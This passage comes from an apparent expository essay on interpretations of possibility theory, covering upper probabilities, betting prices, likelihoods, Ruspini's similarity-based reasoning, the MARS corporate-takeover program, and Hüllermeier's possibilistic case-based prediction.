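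Multiplying ordinal degrees can produce comparisons that depend on the labels rather than on anyone's opinion. For example, the product of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.36, which is less than 0.4. Relabelling 0.6 as 0.9 and 0.4 as 0.5 preserves their order, but the product is now 0.81, which is more than 0.5. An order alone also can't express that a world is impossible, because its lowest world is only the least plausible one. A scale of grades can reserve its lowest grade for impossible worlds.

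### The highest probability that the evidence allows

The upper-probability reading gives meaning to the size of each degree. Suppose a rocket has failed, and exactly one of the valve, the pump and the software caused the failure. An engineer is at least 50% confident that it was the valve, at least 80% confident that it was the valve or the pump, and certain that it was one of the three. These sets are nested, since each contains the one before.

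The possibility of a cause is 1 minus the engineer's confidence in the largest set that leaves it out. Every set includes the valve, so its possibility is 1. The engineer's confidence in the largest set without the pump is 0.5, so the pump's possibility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The engineer's confidence in the largest set without the software is 0.8, so the software's possibility is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The distribution π = (1, 0.5, 0.2) then stands for every probability measure P that satisfies

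P(A) ≤ Π(A) for every event A.

Martin, Singer and Williams (2025), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, call this collection of measures by its standard name, the *credal set*. Here it contains every P that gives the valve a probability of at least 0.5 and "valve or pump" at least 0.8. The measures (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0, 0) belong to it, but (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) does not, because it gives "pump or software" a probability of 0.6, which exceeds that event's possibility of 0.5.

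Π(A) is the highest probability that any member of the set gives to A, and N(A) is the lowest. The probability of "pump" therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of "valve or pump" lies between 0.8 and 1. A possibility of 0.6 is correct if the information allows a probability as high as 0.6 but no higher.

We can test these degrees over many cases. All the causes with a possibility of 0.2 or less together form an event whose possibility is at most 0.2, so every P in the credal set must give that event a probability of at most 0.2. Martin and colleagues compare this property to that of a *p-value*, the statistical measure that falls to 0.05 or below in at most 5% of experiments when the hypothesis under test is true. If investigators of 1,000 accidents found that in 300 of them the engineer had graded the true cause 0.2 or less, her degrees would be too low.

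However, this test can only show that a degree of possibility is too low, so an engineer who gives every cause a possibility of 1 can never fail it. Frequencies can show that 0.6 was too low and that 0.7 would have been safe. To show that 0.7 was needlessly high, we also have to require the distribution to be as informative as the evidence permits.

### From probability to possibility and back

If the records are good enough to settle the probabilities, we can look for the most informative possibility distribution that respects them. Suppose that the valve causes half of all failures, the pump 30% and the software 20%, so p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). We list the causes from most to least probable, and give each one the sum of its own probability and those of all the causes after it:

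- π(valve) = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1
- π(pump) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5
- π(software) = 0.2

The general formula is πᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ, with the probabilities in descending order. When no two probabilities are equal, each outcome's degree of possibility is the chance that it or a less probable outcome occurs. Outcomes with equal probabilities should have equal possibilities, so each gets the sum of all the tied probabilities and all lower ones.

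The event "pump or software" has probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Its possibility is the larger of 0.5 and 0.2, which is also 0.5, so the bound holds with equality. The bound is loose for "valve or software", which has probability 0.7 and possibility 1.

No distribution that ranks the causes in the same order can have lower degrees. The possibility of "pump or software" must be at least 0.5, so the pump, which ranks above the software, must have a degree of at least 0.5. The software's degree must be at least 0.2, its own probability. The condition about order matters because (1, 0.3, 0.5) also satisfies every bound but makes the software more possible than the pump, even though the software is less probable.

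Dividing every probability by the largest one is simpler, but Dubois and Prade show that the result can violate the bounds. The method turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (1, 0.6, 0.4), which satisfies them. But it turns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (1, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the last two causes together a possibility of 1/3, below their probability of 0.4. With three worlds, the method fails exactly when the largest probability p₁ is above 0.5 and the second largest is below p₁(1 − p₁).

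For measurements that follow a bell-shaped distribution, the possibility of a value is the probability of a result at least as far from the centre. On a normal curve, the possibility is about 0.32 for a value one standard deviation from the mean and about 0.05 for a value two standard deviations away. A possibility of 0.6 means that 60% of results lie at least that far out, which anyone can check with enough data. Statisticians usually report a single interval, most often at the 95% level. Dubois and colleagues point out that this level is arbitrary, and that a possibility distribution keeps the intervals for all levels.

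Moving from P to π loses information. Someone who receives only π = (1, 0.5, 0.2) can't tell whether the probabilities were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) or anything else in the credal set. Recovering a single P requires an added assumption, and different assumptions give different answers.

If the recipient knows that the sender used the transformation above, she can recover the original probabilities by subtraction. They were 0.2 for the software, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the pump and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the valve. If she knows only the engineer's confidence sets, she might instead treat the differences 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as weights on the sets {valve}, {valve, pump} and {valve, pump, software}, and divide each weight equally among the members of its set. The valve then gets 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.067 = 0.717, the pump 0.217 and the software 0.067. Both distributions belong to the credal set, and π alone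 gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### A likelihood maximised over a hypothesis

A *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to data already observed. Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. If its chance of heads is θ, the likelihood of this sequence is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which is highest at θ = 0.7. Dividing every likelihood by the highest one gives numbers from 0 to 1, with the best hypothesis at 1, as a possibility distribution requires. The hypothesis θ = 0.5 then has a degree of possibility of 0.44, and θ = 0.55 has 0.62. The data and the statistical model completely determine these degrees, so anyone can recompute them.

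The maximum rule applies to hypotheses that cover several values of θ. "The coin does not favour heads", for example, includes every θ up to 0.5. The likelihood of this hypothesis is an average over those values, weighted by their prior probabilities, so the data alone don't determine it. But an average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the largest relative likelihood in the range, 0.44 at θ = 0.5, is an upper bound whatever the prior probabilities are. Dubois, Moral and Prade (1995), in *A semantics for possibility theory based on likelihoods*, built an interpretation on this kind of maximum, taken over a family of likelihood functions, and presented it as exact.

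A relative likelihood of 0.44 still doesn't limit how often anyone will be wrong. Martin and colleagues add such a limit by calculating how often a coin with chance θ of heads would produce data that fit θ at least as badly as the observed data. For θ = 0.5, such data have at most 3 heads or at least 7, which happens in about 34% of sets of ten tosses. The same hypothesis and data thus have a possibility of 0.44 on the first reading and 0.34 on the second.

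### Betting prices

Robin Giles proposed in 1982 that an event's degree of possibility is the lowest price at which someone would sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event occurs. Walley illustrates the idea with the statement "Mary is young". If the statement gives "Mary is at least 30" a possibility of 0.4 and a necessity of 0, the listener would sell a ticket on Mary being at least 30 for any price above 40 cents, but she would not buy one at any price. Giles thus drops de Finetti's requirement of a single price for buying and selling.

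Walley also shows how a listener could derive the curve for "young" without relying on vague terms. The listener judges how strongly the statement "Mary is young" supports each upper limit on Mary's age. In his example, the lower probability that Mary is no older than w is 0 up to age 15, then rises in a straight line to 1 at age 40. The possibility of w is 1 minus this number, so it is 0.6 at age 25 and 0.4 at age 30. A degree of 0.6 for age 25 then means that, given the statement, the probability that Mary is over 25 is at most 60%, a claim that someone could dispute or bet on.

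However, only unusual bettors have prices that fit a possibility measure, because an event and its negation can't both have a necessity above 0. Someone who would pay 30 cents for a ticket on rain and 20 cents for a ticket on no rain has reasonable prices, but no possibility measure matches them. Combining simple judgements can also produce upper probabilities that don't form a possibility measure. Suppose we learn that Mary is probably young (under 40) and probably over 10, where "probably" means a probability of at least 0.5. "Under 10" and "over 40" then each have an upper probability of 0.5. But Mary could be equally likely to be under 10 or over 40, with no chance of being in between, so the upper probability of "under 10 or over 40" is 1, whereas the maximum rule would give 0.5.

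Dubois, Prade and Smets kept de Finetti's single price but denied that it reveals everything a person believes. A gambler who would pay the same for a ticket on each of three causes may know that the causes are equally frequent, or may know nothing about them. They build on Smets's *transferable belief model*, which represents beliefs by weights on sets of worlds. A weight on {valve, pump} supports the claim that one of the two was the cause, without favouring either. When the gambler has to bet, she divides each weight equally among the members of its set, and her price for each member is the total it receives.

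Many different patterns of belief lead to the same prices. Dubois and colleagues choose the one that commits the person to the least, and they prove that its sets are always nested, so that it corresponds to a possibility distribution. The degree of each world ω is

π(ω) = Σ min(p(ω), p(ω′)), summed over all worlds ω′.

If tickets on the valve, the pump and the software cost 50, 30 and 20 cents, the valve's degree of possibility is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, the pump's is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the software's is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. With three causes, the least probable one's degree is three times its ticket price in dollars, so it would need a price of about 23 cents to reach 0.7.

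The difficulty comes from choosing the least committed belief. *A definition of subjective possibility*, a later version of the work, calls the result "the least biased representation" of a person's knowledge that is compatible with her bets. But it is a cautious guess about her beliefs, not a measurement of them. A dice player who knows from thousands of throws that a die is fair would pay the same for a ticket on each face. The formula would then give every face a possibility of 1, just as it would for someone who knew nothing about the die. Giang objects that the model can't explain why people often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones, because in the model they bet according to ordinary probabilities in both cases.

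Giang's alternative also uses choices, but it treats attitudes to known risks and to complete ignorance separately. In one example, an investor accepts a certain 0.15 units of money in exchange for a gamble that pays 0.2 if Greece stays in both the EU and the eurozone, and nothing otherwise. Given her attitude to ignorance, the gamble would be worth 0.2 to her if that outcome had a possibility of 1. Dividing the utility of 0.15 by the utility of 0.2 gives the outcome a degree of possibility of 0.86. If gambles on the same outcome with other stakes produce a different degree, her choices break one of the theory's assumptions. The number can therefore be refuted, but only after measuring the investor's attitudes to risk and ignorance.

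### One theory with several readings

A theory can benefit from having several readings. Frequencies and betting prices both obey the rules of probability, so a result about the rules holds for both, and possibility theory benefits in the same way. In *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks*, Aambø (2026) deliberately studies the rules apart from what the numbers mean. He shows that a rule for combining two degrees on an ordered scale must be the minimum if it meets three conditions: raising either degree never lowers the result, combining a degree with itself leaves it unchanged, and combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. If x is the smaller of x and y, combining x with y gives at least x, the result of combining x with itself, and at most x, the result of combining x with 1.

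This is a partial answer to Walley, who knew of no interpretation that justified the usual minimum and maximum rules. It applies only when the conditions suit the case. For example, two independent witnesses should usually count for more than one witness heard twice, but the minimum rule does not account for this.

Dubois and colleagues justify the minimum and maximum rules under different readings of a degree of possibility. In their betting account, the minimum gives the least committed belief that is at least as informative as each of two sources. In their account based on confidence sets, the maximum gives the most informative distribution that covers two sets of data pooled in unknown proportions. The designer of a system that applies both rules to the same numbers can't rely on both arguments without explaining how one number can have both meanings.

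Walley prefers to treat degrees of possibility as upper probabilities and keep only the rules that this reading supports. He grants that, read this way, the degrees are simple and useful for information in vague words such as "young". In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999), he still considered them too special to represent some common types of uncertainty. Dubois, Prade and Smets see the theory's simplicity as a reason to keep it, since it can approximate more complicated theories. The upper-probability reading also leaves out people who can only say which of two worlds is more plausible, and the ordinal theory requires less of them.

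The ambiguity causes practical errors when people take a number from one reading and use it under another without converting it. If the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) come from accident records and we want the tightest upper bounds, the software has a possibility of 0.2. If they are betting prices and we want the least committed belief behind them, its possibility is 0.6. A diagnostic program that ignores causes with a possibility below 0.5 would ignore the software in the first case and investigate it in the second.

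## How can similarity to other situations support a conclusion?

Dutta and Bonissone's account depends on how closely one possible world resembles another, whereas upper probabilities, betting prices and grades of surprise describe what someone expects or believes. Ruspini, their source for this view, started from a limitation of classical logic. If the temperature is 29°C, "it is 28°C" and "it is below freezing" are equally false in classical logic, but someone deciding what to wear can safely act on the first and not on the second. Ruspini's model adds a measure of resemblance between possible worlds, so that a statement can be false but close to true, and a conclusion about one situation can apply in a looser form to a similar one.

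### Measuring resemblance

A *similarity relation* S gives each pair of worlds a degree of resemblance from 0 to 1. Ruspini requires three things of it:

- A world has a similarity of 1 to itself, and a lower similarity to every other world.
- S(w, w′) = S(w′, w).
- S(w, w″) ≥ T(S(w, w′), S(w′, w″)).

The last condition is a form of transitivity. If w closely resembles w′, and w′ closely resembles w″, then w and w″ can't be completely unlike. The operation T combines the first two degrees of resemblance to give the minimum resemblance between w and w″. Ruspini argues that any reasonable T must be a *triangular norm*, an operation that generalises "and" to degrees. The order and grouping of the degrees don't affect the result, raising a degree never lowers the result, and combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. The best-known triangular norms are the Łukasiewicz norm, max(0, a + b −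 1), the product, ab, and the minimum.

The quantity 1 − S behaves like a distance. With the Łukasiewicz norm, the transitivity condition becomes the triangle inequality, so the distance from w to w″ is at most the sum of the distances from w to w′ and from w′ to w″. With the minimum, the distance from w to w″ is at most the larger of the other two. A distance with this property is called an *ultrametric*. It suits classifications in which small groups lie inside larger ones. For example, the similarity of two animals might depend only on whether they share a species, a genus or just a family.

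Temperatures provide a simple example of S. Suppose that two temperatures x and y, in degrees Celsius, have the similarity

S(x, y) = max(0, 1 − |x − y|/10).

Then 28°C and 29°C have a similarity of 0.9, and temperatures ten or more degrees apart have a similarity of 0. This S satisfies the transitivity condition with the Łukasiewicz norm.

Ruspini connects S to modal logic, the logic of "possibly" and "necessarily". Modal logicians use an *accessibility relation* to specify which worlds count as alternatives to a given world. "Possibly p" is true in a world if p is true in at least one world accessible from it. Ruspini replaces this relation with a family of relations, one for each level α between 0 and 1. World w′ is accessible from w at level α if S(w, w′) ≥ α. When it is 28°C, "at least 30°C" is possible to degree 0.8 but not to degree 0.9, because 30°C is 2°C away.

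### Degrees of implication and consistence

If q doesn't imply p, some worlds in which q is true (q-worlds) lie outside the set of p-worlds. We can then ask how far we would have to stretch the set of p-worlds to cover them. Ruspini finds the most similar p-world for each q-world and then takes the worst case. The result is the *degree of implication*:

I(p|q) = inf over q-worlds w′ of sup over p-worlds w of S(w, w′).

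With finitely many worlds, "inf" means the smallest value and "sup" the largest. The *degree of consistence* takes the best case instead:

C(p|q) = sup over q-worlds w′ of sup over p-worlds w of S(w, w′).

Suppose the evidence leaves open every temperature from 24°C to 27°C, and p is "at least 28°C". The worst case is 24°C, four degrees short, so the degree of implication is 0.6. The best case is 27°C, one degree short, so the degree of consistence is 0.9. Whatever the actual temperature is, p's closeness to truth is between 0.6 and 0.9. Ruspini uses "necessity" for any lower bound on the degree of implication and "possibility" for any upper bound on the degree of consistence.

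The degree of consistence obeys the maximum rule because the world in "p or q" closest to the evidential set must be either the closest p-world or the closest q-world. *On Ruspini's Models of Similarity-Based Approximate Reasoning* (Esteva, Godo and colleagues, 2020) points out that C is therefore a possibility measure once we fix the evidence. The degree π of a world is its similarity to the nearest world in the evidential set. In the example, every temperature from 24°C to 27°C has a degree of 1, 28°C has 0.9 and 30°C has 0.7. A possibility of 0.6 for a temperature is therefore correct if the nearest temperature the evidence leaves open is four degrees away.

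### Chaining similarities

Classical logic lets us chain implications. If q implies r and r implies p, then q implies p. Ruspini proves a graded version, the simplest form of what Zadeh called the *generalised modus ponens*:

I(p|q) ≥ T(I(p|r), I(r|q)).

The proof follows from the transitivity of S. Suppose that I(r|q) = 0.7 and I(p|r) = 0.8. Starting from any q-world, we can find an r-world with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. From that r-world we can find a p-world with a similarity of at least 0.8. By transitivity, the similarity between the first world and the last is at least T(0.8, 0.7). This holds for every q-world, so it holds for the worst one. (If there is no closest world, we can choose worlds as near to the bound as we like, and the result still holds for a continuous norm.)

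On the temperature scale, let q be "at least 20°C", r "at least 23°C" and p "at least 25°C". The worst case for the first step is 20°C, which is three degrees short of r, and the worst case for the second step is 23°C, which is two degrees short of p. The two degrees of implication are therefore 0.7 and 0.8. The norms give different bounds for the whole chain:

| Norm | Bound on I(p\|q) | Is it correct for this S? |
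|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.5 | Yes |
| Product | 0.56 | No |
| Minimum | 0.7 | No |

We can check the answer directly. The worst case is 20°C, which is five degrees below 25°C, so I(p|q) is 0.5. The product and the minimum both overestimate the resemblance.

Choosing a norm is therefore a claim about S, and the claim can be false. If the minimum were correct for temperatures, small differences would never add up to a large one. Neighbouring whole degrees have a similarity of 0.9, so 0°C and 40°C would also have a similarity of at least 0.9, but this S gives them 0. Esteva and colleagues note that with the minimum, the relation "similar to at least degree α" always sorts the worlds into separate classes, and temperatures do not divide this way. The product would be correct for a similarity that falls by a fixed proportion with each degree, such as 0.9 raised to the power of the difference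 in temperature.

Even the right norm gives only a lower bound on the degree to which q implies p. If q is "exactly 20°C", r is "exactly 23°C" and p is "exactly 21°C", the two steps again have degrees of 0.7 and 0.8, but q implies p to degree 0.9 because the second step goes back towards the start. The bound also weakens quickly as chains get longer. With the Łukasiewicz norm, four steps of 0.8 guarantee a degree of only 0.2, and five steps guarantee nothing.

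Ruspini's full version of the rule covers statements of the form "if p, then q" when the facts match p only approximately. With the Łukasiewicz norm, such a statement has a strength of 0.7 if, in every world that the evidence leaves open, q is at most 0.3 further from true than p is. Suppose that "if it is at least 30°C, the road surface softens" has this strength, and that it is 28°C, which makes the condition 0.8 close to true. The conclusion is then at least 0.5 close to true. This degree measures how closely the actual situation resembles some situation with a soft road, rather than the probability that the road softens.

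### Close to true and known to be false

The difference from the epistemic reading, on which π describes what someone knows, is clearest when the evidence leaves only one world. Suppose an accurate thermometer shows 28°C, and p is again "at least 30°C". The worst and best cases are then the same, so the degrees of implication and consistence are both 0.8. Ruspini's definition therefore allows p to have a necessity of 0.8, although anyone who has read the thermometer knows that p is false.

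On the epistemic reading, p has a necessity of 0, because "not p" is true in the only remaining world and so has a possibility of 1. Using the degree of consistence as the possibility measure gives the same result, because 28°C is a "not p" world and has a similarity of 1 to itself. Ruspini (1990), in *Advanced Methods of Approximate Reasoning*, a report to the US Army Research Office, acknowledged that the model didn't link its two notions through negation. He was looking for another kind of negation to link them, based on opposites such as "rich" and "poor" instead of "rich" and "not rich".

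The two kinds of necessity also treat "and" differently. If it is exactly 25°C, then "at most 24°C" and "at least 26°C" are each close to true, to degree 0.9. No temperature satisfies both, so their conjunction has a degree of 0. Epistemic necessity takes the minimum for "and", so two contradictory statements can't both have a necessity of 0.9. Esteva and colleagues draw the general lesson that approximate conclusions can't always be combined, because each may be close to the truth in a different direction.

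In *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, another text from the early 1990s that went online late, Lang, Dubois and Prade (2013) described their own *possibilistic logic* and Ruspini's logic as complete opposites. Possibilistic logic attaches a degree of certainty to each statement, and these degrees rank worlds by plausibility. They called it a logic of preference between worlds. They called Ruspini's a logic of "graded indiscernibility" because its degrees measure how hard it is to tell two worlds apart.

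In one example, an expert is certain to degree 0.8 that some hostages will be freed, and to degree 0.6 that a politician, Peter, will win an election if they are. Together, these statements have a necessity of min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6, and they entail that Peter will win, so his victory has a necessity of at least 0.6. The minimum is the right way to combine the degrees here because a conclusion is at least as certain as its premises taken together. This reasoning doesn't require a world in which Peter wins to resemble one in which he loses. Taking the minimum of similarities on the temperature scale, however, gives a false bound.

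Dutta and Bonissone describe possibilistic reasoning as a search for a similar statement that does hold. This description therefore fits Ruspini's model but not possibilistic logic. It also explains why they didn't see such reasoning as competing with probability. Ruspini remarks that being in one situation doesn't make a similar situation more likely. For example, a temperature of 28°C today can be 0.8 similar to 30°C even in a place that never reaches 30°C.

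### Reasoning from precedents in MARS

Dutta and Bonissone applied these ideas in MARS, their prototype takeover program. It simulated the reasoning of the *raider* that tries to buy a company, the *target* company, and the professional investors who bet on the outcome. They wanted MARS to combine general rules with *case-based reasoning*, which solves a new problem by finding and adapting similar problems from the past.

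Antitrust law needs both. The US Department of Justice's 1982 guidelines contained numerical rules, such as treating a market as highly concentrated if a standard index of concentration exceeded 1,800 after a merger. But courts also relied on precedents. When Mobil bid $5.1 billion for Marathon in November 1981, Marathon sued under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Together the companies would have had an estimated 10% of the US petrol market. Judge Manos ruled against Mobil and cited two earlier mergers that courts had found unlawful:

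| Case | National market share | Highest local share cited |
|---|---|---|
| Brown Shoe (1962) | Over 5% | 57%, in some cities |
| Pabst Brewing (1966) | 4.49% | 23.95%, in Wisconsin |

MARS ran on RUM, the Reasoning with Uncertainty Module, a general program for reasoning with uncertain rules. RUM gave each fact A an interval from L(A), the degree to which the evidence confirms A, to U(A), which is 1 minus the degree to which the evidence refutes it. The width of the interval represents ignorance. Each rule had a *sufficiency*, which is how strongly its conditions support its conclusion, and a *necessity*, which in RUM meant how strongly the failure of those conditions counts against the conclusion. Users could combine degrees with any of five triangular norms. Three are described above, and the other two are intermediate norms, one of which combines 0.8 and 0.7 into about 0.53 and the other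 into about 0.60.

Dutta and Bonissone stored each precedent as a rule, replacing the companies' names with the roles "raider" and "target" and turning the reasons for the judgment into conditions. To compare a new takeover with the precedent, MARS put the new companies into these roles and calculated how well they met each condition. Suppose a new takeover meets three conditions to degrees of at least 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rule has a sufficiency of 0.9. With the Łukasiewicz norm, the conditions together have a degree of at least 0.6, and the conclusion that the antitrust suit will succeed has a degree of at least 0.5. With the minimum, both degrees are at least 0.8.

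The precedent then became one of several arguments. Another rule might state that a suit is likely to succeed if the target has a strong political lobby. RUM combined such arguments with a *triangular conorm*, an operation that generalises "or". Each norm T has a corresponding conorm, given by 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). A norm that gives lower degrees for "and" has a conorm that gives higher degrees when arguments are combined. Dutta and Bonissone call the Łukasiewicz norm the most conservative because it gives the lowest degrees for "and", but its conorm adds the degrees up to a limit of 1, so arguments of 0.5 and 0.3 together give 0.8. The conorm of the minimum is the maximum, which gives only 0.5 for the same arguments.

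The design's main advantage was that the same program could use both precedents and rules without changing its method of inference. Its link to Ruspini's semantics is looser than Dutta and Bonissone suggest. In Ruspini's account, the structure of S determines which norms are valid, whereas in RUM the user chose a norm according to how cautious the conclusions should be. The matching procedure also checked only how well a new deal met the conditions that someone had extracted from an old one, and did not measure the distance between the two whole cases.

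Dutta and Bonissone acknowledged that turning a judgment into a rule was difficult and that the library of cases was bound to be incomplete. They did not report comparing MARS's advice with the outcomes of real takeovers. A precedent shows only that a court once blocked a similar merger. To estimate the probability that the next suit will succeed, we would also need to know how many similar mergers courts allowed.

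### Predicting from past cases

Later researchers used similarity more directly. Dubois, Hüllermeier and Prade (2000), in *Flexible control of case-based prediction in the framework of possibility theory*, built a method on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. Hüllermeier, in *Possibilistic Instance-Based Learning*, developed it into a learning program called PossIBL. Its basic principle is that the more similar two cases are, the more plausible it is that their outcomes are similar.

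Let x be a new case, y a possible outcome, and xᵢ and yᵢ the description and outcome of past case i. The support for y is

δ(y) = max over past cases i of min(S₁(x, xᵢ), S₂(y, yᵢ)),

where S₁ measures the similarity of cases and S₂ the similarity of outcomes. Suppose that a car sold for $10,500 and that a second car has a similarity of 0.8 to it. The price of $10,500 then has a support of 0.8 for the second car. If $10,700 has a similarity of 0.9 to $10,500, it also has a support of 0.8, since min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8. A price with a similarity of 0.5 to $10,500 has a support of 0.5. This calculation goes directly from a past case to the new one, so it doesn't require S₁ to be transitive.

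With no information, the possibility distribution π is 1 everywhere, and new information can only lower it. The degree δ starts at 0 everywhere instead and rises as examples accumulate. A support of 0 means only that no similar case has had a similar outcome, so the outcome may still be possible.

Hüllermeier also defines an upper degree, which falls when a very similar case has had a very different outcome. If an outcome has a lower degree of 0 and an upper degree of 1, there is no relevant evidence for or against it. If both degrees are 0, there is clear evidence against it. If the lower degree exceeds the upper one, close precedents conflict.

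Researchers have also varied how cases combine. *Flexible control of case-based prediction* lets experts limit how far the program extrapolates from an unusual case. *Efficient algorithm for estimation of qualitative expected utility in possibilistic case-based reasoning* (2012) uses the same basic formula to assess the likely results of decisions. It compares two situations attribute by attribute and takes the lowest attribute similarity as their overall similarity.

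### Where the degrees of similarity come from

All of these methods depend on the choice of S. The mathematics does not determine whether Mobil's bid resembled the Brown Shoe merger to degree 0.9 or 0.4, or whether local market shares should count more than national ones. Even a numerical scale such as temperature does not settle the choice. The formula used above gives 1°C and −1°C a similarity of 0.8, the same as 27°C and 29°C, but for a gardener with seedlings outside, the first pair is very different and the second is practically the same.

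In *Truth as Utility*, a paper from the early 1990s, Ruspini (2013) proposed deriving S from preferences. Two situations resemble each other if they are about equally good in every relevant respect. Each world has a degree of desirability from 0 to 1 for each goal or constraint. In the version that fits the Łukasiewicz norm, the similarity of two worlds is 1 minus the largest difference between their degrees on any one goal or constraint. If the gardener rates 1°C at 0.9 for the safety of the seedlings and −1°C at 0.1, the two temperatures have a similarity of 0.2. If 27°C and 29°C are both perfectly safe, they have a similarity of 1 and count as the same situation for this purpose.

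This gives a reason for choosing one metric over another and explains why different purposes need different metrics. However, it replaces a judgement about similarity with several judgements about desirability, and someone has to justify those numbers too. It also suits decisions better than predictions. Two takeovers may be equally attractive to a raider on every criterion and still have different prospects in court, unless the criteria include the features that judges care about.

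Hüllermeier instead requires less of the similarity metric. The basic formula for δ uses only the maximum and the minimum, so a scale of grades such as "completely different", "very similar" and "identical" is enough if cases and outcomes share it. Methods that add up weighted cases require numerical degrees of similarity. Suppose one similar patient died after a treatment and two others survived. The death balances the two survivals if the patient who died is twice as similar to the current patient as each of the others, and Hüllermeier asks what "twice as similar" could mean. An ordinal scale still has to rank the cases correctly. The only general test is whether the cases it ranks as similar have similar outcomes, which requires data on outcomes.

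### Turning similar cases into probabilities

Those same data can produce probabilities, which raises the question of why we need degrees of possibility at all. The *k-nearest-neighbour* method finds the k past cases that are most similar to the new one. If four of a patient's five nearest neighbours survived, the estimated probability of survival is 4/5. Hüllermeier shows that this follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose that n cases include nᵢ with outcome i, and that a small region around the new case contains k cases, of which kᵢ have that outcome. The overall share of outcome i is nᵢ/n, a case with that outcome falls in the region with a frequency of kᵢ/nᵢ, and any case falls there with a frequency of k/n. The probability of outcome i in the region is therefore

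(nᵢ/n) × (kᵢ/nᵢ) ÷ (k/n) = kᵢ/k.

The nearest neighbours serve as a reference class chosen by similarity. The reference class problem remains, since a different metric would give different neighbours, but similarity and probability can still be used together. Similarity is therefore not by itself a reason to use possibility theory.

Hüllermeier replies that the two methods measure different things. The nearest-neighbour method gives relative support, because its probabilities must add up to 1 however distant the neighbours are. In one example, someone wants to predict a student's physics grade and knows only that the student got 5 out of 10 in sports. If sports has a similarity of 0 to physics, the other method gives every grade a support of 0, while the nearest-neighbour method predicts a 5 with probability 1.

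Ignoring remote cases can also improve predictions. Suppose that a stall opens whenever the temperature is at least 15°C, and that all temperatures from 0°C to 30°C are equally common. Someone who doesn't know the rule and has seen only one day could predict the same result for the next day, and would be right half of the time. If she did this only when the two days' temperatures were within 10 degrees of each other, and tossed a coin otherwise, she would be right two-thirds of the time. But Hüllermeier accepts that probabilistic methods can also use a fixed neighbourhood, and that they run into difficulty only when no past case falls inside it, because they then have no data from which to calculate a probability.

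This problem arose when Hüllermeier applied PossIBL to records of 132 heart-attack patients, with about ten attributes each, to predict whether a patient would survive for at least a year. With so few records, the program often gave low support to both outcomes. Low support for both means that past cases are not enough to make a forecast for the patient, which is different from a survival probability of 1/2.

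The methods also differ in whether the number of similar cases matters. Suppose the student got 10 in chemistry, whose similarity to physics is 0.75, and 3 in each of French, Spanish and philosophy, whose similarity is 1/3. A weighted nearest-neighbour method adds the similarities for each grade, which gives 1 for a 3 and 0.75 for a 10, so it predicts a 3. The maximum rule takes only the largest similarity for each grade, which gives 1/3 for a 3 and 0.75 for a 10, so it predicts a 10. Hüllermeier points out that French and Spanish may be evidence of the same thing, a weakness in languages, so it is doubtful whether they should count twice. A compromise is to combine degrees a and b into a + b − ab, so that each further case adds support, but less each time. This gives about 0.70 for a 3, so the prediction is still a 10.

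Hüllermeier tested this compromise on samples with different amounts of bias. Each training set had 20 cases from two overlapping classes, and in the biased sets one class was more common than in the cases to predict. As the bias grew, error rates rose fastest for methods that used several neighbours. PossIBL did almost as well as these methods on unbiased samples, and as well as the single-nearest-neighbour method on strongly biased ones.

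On five standard data sets, a simpler version of PossIBL that used the maximum rule had about the same accuracy as the best of four nearest-neighbour methods:

| Data set | PossIBL | Best nearest-neighbour method |
|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 87.8% | 84.9% |
| Iris plants | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Glass | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Diabetes | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Wine | 71.5% | 71.6% |

These results don't show that the maximum rule predicts better than a frequency. When outcomes are either the same or different, the rule always chooses the outcome of the single nearest neighbour. PossIBL's results differed from those of the nearest-neighbour method only because PossIBL learned to give less weight to unusual cases, and a probabilistic program could do the same. Hüllermeier proves that, with suitable choices of similarity and conorm, the possibilistic and probabilistic methods rank the outcomes in the same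 order.

The main weakness of support that ignores frequency is clearest in large samples. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients almost identical to a new one, and 900 of them survived an operation. Under the maximum rule, survival and death both have a support close to 1, because each has happened to a very similar patient. The same would be true if only 100 had survived, so the new patient needs the frequency to distinguish between the two cases.

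## Is a degree of truth a degree of belief?

"Mary is young" can be uncertain in two ways. If we know that Mary is 28, the statement has a degree of truth of 0.7, because that is how well the word "young" fits her on Zadeh's curve. If we know only that she is either 18 or 60, and we think the two equally likely, our degree of belief that she is young is 0.5, although the statement is either completely true or completely false. Seeing her passport could change our degree of belief, but it would not change the degree to which "young" fits a 28-year-old.

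In *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, a set of comments from the late 1980s by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues, the fuzzy-control researcher Hamid Berenji drew a similar contrast. "Mary is young" has no clear boundary, while "Mary is a teenager" has a sharp one but leaves her age open between 13 and 19. Berenji recommended many-valued logic for the first kind of statement and probability or possibility theory for the second.

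### Two bottles in the desert

James Bezdek, another fuzzy-set researcher, used an example to show why the difference matters. A traveller dying of thirst finds two bottles. The first is labelled as having a membership of 0.91 in the fuzzy set of drinkable liquids, and the second as having a 0.91 probability of being drinkable. The first liquid is close to pure water. It might be swamp water, which tastes bad but is unlikely to kill anyone. Of 100 bottles labelled like the second, about 91 contain something drinkable and the other nine could contain poison, so the traveller should drink from the first bottle.

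If she tests both liquids first, the membership stays at 0.91 because testing doesn't change the swamp water, but the probability changes to 1 or 0.

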